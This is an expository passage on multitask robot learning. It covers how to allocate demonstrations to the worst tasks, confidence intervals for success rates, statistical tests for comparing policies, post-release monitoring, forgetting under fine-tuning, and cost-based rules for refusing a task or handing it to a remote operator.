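Zha and colleagues estimate such gains from data the developer already has. They train policies with different amounts of the existing demonstrations, fit a power law to the results and extend the curve to the planned budget. Four amounts were often enough to fit a curve. They group data by condition, such as lighting or table height, rather than by task. With 100 new demonstrations, collecting for the pair of conditions with the steepest curve gave 66.9% average success over five simulated tasks, compared with 58.5% when collecting for the condition with the lowest success rate. When several curves were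 about equally steep, spreading the budget worked better. Because these scores are averages, they don't show which rule is best for the worst condition.

The ten-task benchmark shows how rough such estimates can be. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, putting the bowl on the cabinet and racking the wine bottle both had a 0% success rate with long-tailed data. With the balanced dataset, the bowl task gained 52 points from 39 more demonstrations (1.3 points each), and the bottle task gained 11 points from 33 (0.3 each). In the rerun by Chen and colleagues, the bottle task gained more per demonstration (0.8 points) than the bowl task (0.5). These figures also include gains from other tasks' demonstrations, since nearly all the tasks gained data at once. In the first experiment, the most common task improved by 22 points with no new demonstrations of its own.

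*GUILD* (2026) deliberately uses such help, collecting demonstrations of other tasks to improve a chosen target task. The best division of demonstrations varied a lot, with some targets needing mostly one or two auxiliary tasks and others benefiting from several. Another method, Active Multi-task Fine-tuning, which *Missing Bridges* (2026) describes in detail, chooses the demonstration that should most reduce the policy's uncertainty, averaged over the task mix. A developer who wants to protect the worst task could apply the same calculation to that task alone, since the average is the wrong objective for that purpose.

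Giving new demonstrations to whichever task fails most can leave few for the others. In simulated experiments, Fu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Multitask DAgger*, found that one task with no successes took almost all the new data when the others succeeded more than half the time. They therefore rank the tasks by failure rate, scale the ranks to between 0 and 1 and apply a softmax. With three tasks and a temperature of 1, the worst gets 51% of the new data, the middle one 31% and the best 19%. This keeps a hopeless task from taking all the data, but the ranks don't reflect how much worse the worst task is. They also tried giving more data to tasks whose loss had just fallen fastest, which can help when several tasks have success rates too close to zero to tell them apart.

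A reasonable rule is to record in small batches and repeat these steps before each one:

1. Estimate how much a batch for each task would raise its success rate, using several training runs because single runs vary so much.
2. Find the batch that adds most to the worst task's success rate and the one that adds most to the average. If they are the same, record it.
3. If they differ, divide the average points given up by the worst-task points gained. In the slow case, choosing folding over tidying gives up 0.2 points for 2.0, or 0.1 per point. Moving from Fetch-first to Balanced cost about 0.3 per point, so a developer who accepted that price should accept this one.
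4. Before committing to the worst task, work out how many demonstrations it would need to reach an acceptable level. With b = 0.5, folding would reach 60% with 125 more demonstrations. With b = 0.05, it would need more than 300,000, and the developer should spend the money on a better gripper or a different kind of demonstration instead.

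## Testing whether every user is served

In the household examples so far, the developer knew the robot's success rates. In practice, the developer has to estimate them by having the robot attempt each task many times and counting the successes.

### From task results to user results

The developer tests every task separately and reports both the average and the lowest success rate. The formula for S(q) then gives the success rate for any user mix without further testing. Suppose the household robot attempts each task 100 times and succeeds 95 times at fetching, 90 at tidying and 40 at folding.

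| Measure | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the training mix (60/30/10) | 88% | 85–91% |
| Equal average over tasks | 75% | 71–79% |
| Ana | 91% | 88–94% |
| Carla | 81% | 77–85% |
| Ben | 50.5% | 43–58% |
| An owner who asks only for folding | 40% | 31–50% |

A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For a user mix, its half-width is about 1.96 times the standard error

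√(q₁²s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ + … + qₖ²sₖ(1 − sₖ)/nₖ)

where nᵢ is the number of attempts at task i. Ben's interval is more than twice as wide as Ana's because his result depends almost entirely on folding. If the developer made 200 attempts at folding and 50 at each of the other tasks, Ben's margin would shrink from 7.7 to 5.5 points and Ana's would grow from 3.4 to 4.7. These margins treat the owners' mixes as known, which short request logs don't justify.

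Published results allow the same calculation if they list every task. Nasiriany and colleagues give success rates for 50 kitchen tasks, with 30 attempts at each. They fine-tuned three separate policies for three sets of tasks, so the lowest of the 50 rates isn't the worst-task performance of a single robot. One policy averaged 40.6% on 16 multi-step tasks, with 83% for stacking bowls in a cabinet and 0% for making toast and bringing it to the table. Its average success rate would be 66% for an owner who divided requests evenly among soaking a pan, scrubbing a cutting board, rinsing the sink, stacking bowls and loading the dishwasher, but about 7% for an owner who asked equally often for coffee and toast.

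### How many attempts a task needs

If a robot succeeds in k of n attempts, its measured rate is p = k/n. The Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for robot success rates, runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a robot that succeeds half the time, it gives these ranges:

| Attempts | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
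| 10 | 5 | 24–76% |
| 20 | 10 | 30–70% |
| 40 | 20 | 35–65% |
| 100 | 50 | 40–60% |
| 400 | 200 | 45–55% |

Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many attempts. Observed success rates of 0% or 100% also leave uncertainty about the true rate. With no successes in ten attempts, the interval extends up to 28%, and Luo and colleagues warn against reading such a result as a true rate of zero. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that after 20 successes in 20 attempts, the true rate could be as low as 83.2%.

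Simulated benchmarks often run only a few attempts at each of many tasks. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) ran ten attempts at each of 120 tasks. It estimates a margin of error of about 30 percentage points for a single task with a success rate near 50%, and therefore reports averages by difficulty and type of skill. The best policy it tested, π0.5, succeeded 28.0% of the time overall, with 65.7% on tasks that involve counting and 10.0% on tasks that depend on how an object is used. A developer can use these averages to decide which kinds of task to examine, but needs to run more attempts before promising a success rate for any one task. Tests on real robots can be harder to interpret, because many papers omit the number of attempts. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reviewed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 gave the number of real attempts behind their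 main result.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. If the camera slips one morning, every attempt that morning may fail. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which a robot does one job after another without a reset, recommends treating each run as one observation or accounting for the dependence between its jobs. If 100 attempts are split into ten sessions of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 between attempts in the same session, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large as with independent attempts. The 100 attempts then give about as much information as 36 independent ones.

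### Why the lowest score is usually too low

The task with the lowest measured success rate tends to have had bad luck. If a robot's true success rate is 80% on each of ten tasks and it attempts each task 20 times, the lowest measured rate is about 66% on average. With 50 such tasks and 20 attempts each, it is about 58%, and with ten tasks and 100 attempts each, it is about 74%. Adding tasks to the test can therefore make a policy's worst-task performance appear to fall even though the policy hasn't changed.

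The cleanest correction is to test the apparent worst task again and use only the new attempts. In the example with ten equal tasks, the second test would give 80% on average. Including the first 20 attempts would lower that average, because bad luck in those attempts made the task look worst.

The task with the lowest measured success rate may also not be the true worst task. If a robot's true success rate is 80% on nine tasks and 60% on a tenth, and each task is attempted 20 times, the tenth will score lowest without a tie in only about six of ten evaluations. Retesting the three or four lowest-scoring tasks is therefore safer.

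Joint intervals avoid the second round of testing. For ten tasks, the developer computes a 99.5% interval for each, using z = 2.81, so that all ten intervals contain their true success rates with a probability of about 95%. Suppose each task has a true success rate of 80% and is attempted 20 times. In 28% of such evaluations, at least one task succeeds 12 times or fewer. For a task with 12 successes, the ordinary 95% interval of 39–78% excludes the true rate, while the joint interval of 31–83% includes it.

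The smallest lower bound among the joint intervals is also a cautious floor on the average success rate for any mix of the tested tasks. With 20 attempts per task and a lowest score of 65%, the floor is 35%. With 100 attempts per task and a lowest score of 74%, it is 60%. More testing lets the developer promise a higher success rate from the same robot.

Chance also exaggerates the differences among tasks. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common measures of the gaps between groups have this problem because they ignore the uncertainty in each group's result. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) gives a correction for one such measure, the variance between groups:

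corrected variance = variance of the measured rates − average sampling variance

Each task's sampling variance is roughly p(1 − p)/n, where p is its success rate and n is the number of attempts. On the 16 kitchen tasks, the measured rates have a standard deviation of about 25 points, and subtracting the average sampling variance from their variance lowers it only to 24. Nearly all of the variation is therefore real, and bad luck doesn't explain the policy's failure to make toast. If ten tasks had the same true success rate and 20 attempts each, chance alone would typically give the measured rates a standard deviation of about 9 points.

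### Showing that a task has improved

Comparing two policies takes more attempts than measuring one, because both results are uncertain. According to *Physical AI*, a developer needs about 356 independent attempts per policy to distinguish success rates of 60% and 70%. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of declaring one where none exists. By the same calculation, confirming that folding had improved from 40% to 50% would take about 388 attempts per policy. If each attempt takes five minutes, including the time to crumple the laundry again, testing both policies would take about 65 hours.

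Studies with real robots usually have far fewer attempts. *SHAPE* (2026) uses 20 attempts per task and compares success counts on single tasks with Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. If the old policy succeeds in 10 of 20 attempts, the new one needs 17 successes for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) uses 40 attempts for each combination it tests and reports that it can't resolve differences smaller than about 25 points. A claimed ten-point gain on one task with 20 attempts per policy therefore only suggests that performance on that task may have improved.

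How people run the attempts also matters. For *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), evaluators didn't know which policy was controlling the robot. They tested the policies in random order and matched each starting scene to a reference image on a screen. Other people rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real attempts and disagreed with the recorded success in 2.3% of them.

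That study used stricter tests to account for comparing several policies, but not for comparing them on several tasks, as it notes. If two equally good policies attempt ten tasks and each comparison has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false difference is 40%. So a developer who reports that one task improved should confirm the improvement with fresh attempts, as they should for the task that appears worst.

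Extending an inconclusive test creates a similar problem. Testing once halfway through and again at the end raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 8%. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) developed a sequential test, which lets the evaluator check after every attempt and stop early. It needed up to 32% fewer attempts than earlier sequential methods.

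A newer test by Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, also accepts partial credit. It keeps an evidence score that starts at 1. After each pair of attempts, one with each policy, it multiplies the score by

1 + ξ(new policy's result − old policy's result)

Results lie between 0 and 1, and the method adjusts ξ within the same range using earlier attempts. If ξ stayed at 0.5, a pair in which only the new policy succeeded would multiply the score by 1.5, and the opposite result would halve it. The test ends in favor of the new policy when the score reaches 20, which would take eight straight wins at ξ = 0.5. If the new policy is no better, the score doesn't rise on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The method needed up to 70% fewer attempts than tests with a fixed number of attempts.

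Partial credit is useful for choosing between versions during development, but it can mislead a buyer, because a robot that always stops halfway through folding a shirt gets credit while its owner still has to fold every shirt. On the most complex tasks in the tests by Yang and colleagues, π0.5 averaged a progress score of 0.44 out of 1 but completed only 13.5% of attempts.

### Separating a change in requests from a drop in skill

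After release, the success rate over the whole fleet can fall because owners ask for harder tasks or because the robot has become worse at the same ones. Write q and s for the shares and success rates before the fall, and q′ and s′ for those after it. Then

S′ − S = sum of (q′ᵢ − qᵢ)(sᵢ + s′ᵢ)/2 + sum of (s′ᵢ − sᵢ)(qᵢ + q′ᵢ)/2

The first sum is the part due to the change in mix, and the second is due to the change in skill. In this invented example, the fleet's success rate falls 10.5 points, from 88% to 77.5%.

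| Task | Share of requests | Success rate | Effect of mix | Effect of skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching | 60% → 50% | 95% → 95% | −9.5 | 0 |
| Tidying | 30% → 25% | 90% → 80% | −4.25 | −2.75 |
| Folding | 10% → 25% | 40% → 40% | +6.0 | 0 |
| Total | | 88% → 77.5% | −7.75 | −2.75 |

Only the total of the mix column is clearly meaningful, since one task's share can't grow unless another's shrinks. Almost three quarters of the fall comes from owners asking for more folding. Better folding would fix that part, but undoing the latest software update wouldn't. The drop in tidying needs a separate investigation, perhaps of that update or of worn grippers.

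The two effects can also cancel each other out. If folding fell from 10% to 5% of requests, fetching rose to 65%, and tidying success dropped from 90% to 81%, the fleet's overall success rate would stay at 88%. A developer who watched only the overall rate would miss both the drop in tidying success and the owners who had given up on folding.

A robot's success rate on a task may fall only because the mix of requests within that task has changed. In the earlier example of a robot that folds towels far better than shirts, folding success would drop from 40% to 30% if shirts went from half to two thirds of the items, although the robot would fold each kind of item as well as before. The developer can check for this by repeating a fixed set of test attempts after every update and at regular intervals. If those results are stable while success in homes falls, the requests or the homes have probably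 changed.

Frequent monitoring also produces false alarms. Checking ten tasks every week for a year makes 520 comparisons, and at the 5% level about 26 of them would raise an alarm even if nothing had changed. A stricter threshold or a sequential test designed for repeated checks reduces these false alarms. A single owner's results are harder to monitor than the fleet's, because detecting a drop in success rate from 90% to 80% takes about 200 requests before the drop and 200 after, which could be several months of tidying in one home.

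### Fine-tuning for one owner

A developer could fine-tune Ben's copy of the policy on folding. Suppose this raised its success rate on folding from 40% to 70% but lowered fetching from 95% to 80% and tidying from 90% to 70%. Ben's overall success rate would rise from 50.5% to 71%. If his children later moved out and his requests came to resemble Ana's, his success rate would be 77% with the fine-tuned policy and 91% with the original.

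Nasiriany and colleagues measured a larger loss in simulation. They trained a policy on 65 single-skill tasks, then fine-tuned it on 20 tasks with two or three stages, using only demonstrations of the new tasks. Success on the single-skill tasks fell from 41.5% to 13.9%, while success on the new tasks reached 24.5%. After two more rounds of fine-tuning on longer tasks, success was 10.6% on the single-skill tasks and 1.7% on the two- and three-stage tasks.

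Their figures show how strongly a user must prefer the new tasks for the first round of fine-tuning to help. Even if the original policy never succeeded at them, a user with a share x of requests for new tasks would gain only if

13.9(1 − x) + 24.5x > 41.5(1 − x)

which requires x to be above 53%. The loss might be smaller for a real owner, whose robot would probably need fewer than the 60,000 training steps used here.

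Nasiriany and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the lack of further training on the old tasks, which suggests keeping some old demonstrations in the fine-tuning data. The proportion of old to new demonstrations would need to be chosen carefully. In another experiment, when they trained on the general data and the demonstrations for 50 target tasks together, average success was 22.5%, compared with 51.1% when they trained on the general data first and then fine-tuned on the target tasks. The target demonstrations made up less than a tenth of the recorded hours, so they may have had too little influence when the data were combined.

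A developer can avoid the loss by keeping the original policy and using the fine-tuned one only for folding. If the robot runs a single policy, the test after fine-tuning should cover every task the robot offers, including those the owner never requests, because Ben's log would contain almost no evidence of the damage to fetching.

### When the robot should refuse or hand over

Some tasks will remain below an acceptable level. Whether the robot should attempt them anyway depends on what a failure costs. If a success saves the owner b minutes and a failure costs c minutes, an attempt is worthwhile on average when

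s > c / (b + c)

Suppose a robot saves its owner two minutes when it folds a shirt and wastes three when it fails, because the owner has to untangle the shirt and fold it again. The robot should then fold only if it succeeds more than 60% of the time. At 40%, the owner loses an average of one minute per attempt. If putting away a glass saves one minute and breaking it means 30 minutes of cleaning up, the threshold is 97%.

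The number of test attempts matters here too. Eight successes in 20 attempts give an interval of 22–61%, which just includes the 60% threshold for shirts. The same 40% success rate over 100 attempts gives an interval of 31–50%, which is far enough below the threshold to justify refusing.

Refusals can make a robot look better than it is. If it declined all of Ben's folding, it would succeed at 92.5% of the requests it attempted but complete only 18.5% of his requests. A developer should therefore count refusals as uncompleted requests when reporting Ben's success rate, and tell buyers beforehand which tasks the robot declines.

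Handing the task to a remote employee, as 1X plans for jobs that NEO doesn't know, serves Ben better. If the employee completes 95% of the folding, 94.5% of Ben's requests succeed. But a person then handles 80% of his requests and sees the inside of his home, so the developer should report success rates with and without help separately. The amount of remote work also grows with the fleet. If 10,000 owners make five requests a day, 12.5% of them for folding, and each folding job takes ten minutes, the company needs about 1,040 hours of remote work every day.

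Handing over is simplest before the attempt begins, based on the tested success rate for that task. Handing over midway requires the robot to detect that something has gone wrong, and it may not detect that it is doing the wrong task. In *MESA*, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues counted how often simulated robots completed a task other than the one requested. When π0.5 completed some task, it was the requested one 87.6% of the time in a familiar setting, but only 44.1% of the time with kinds of objects absent from the benchmark's training data. A monitor that checked only whether the arm had put something somewhere would count many of these failures as successes.

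A handover, unlike a refusal, can also give the developer new training data. The employee steers the robot through the task, so with the owner's permission the developer can record each job as a new folding demonstration from a home where the policy needs more data.
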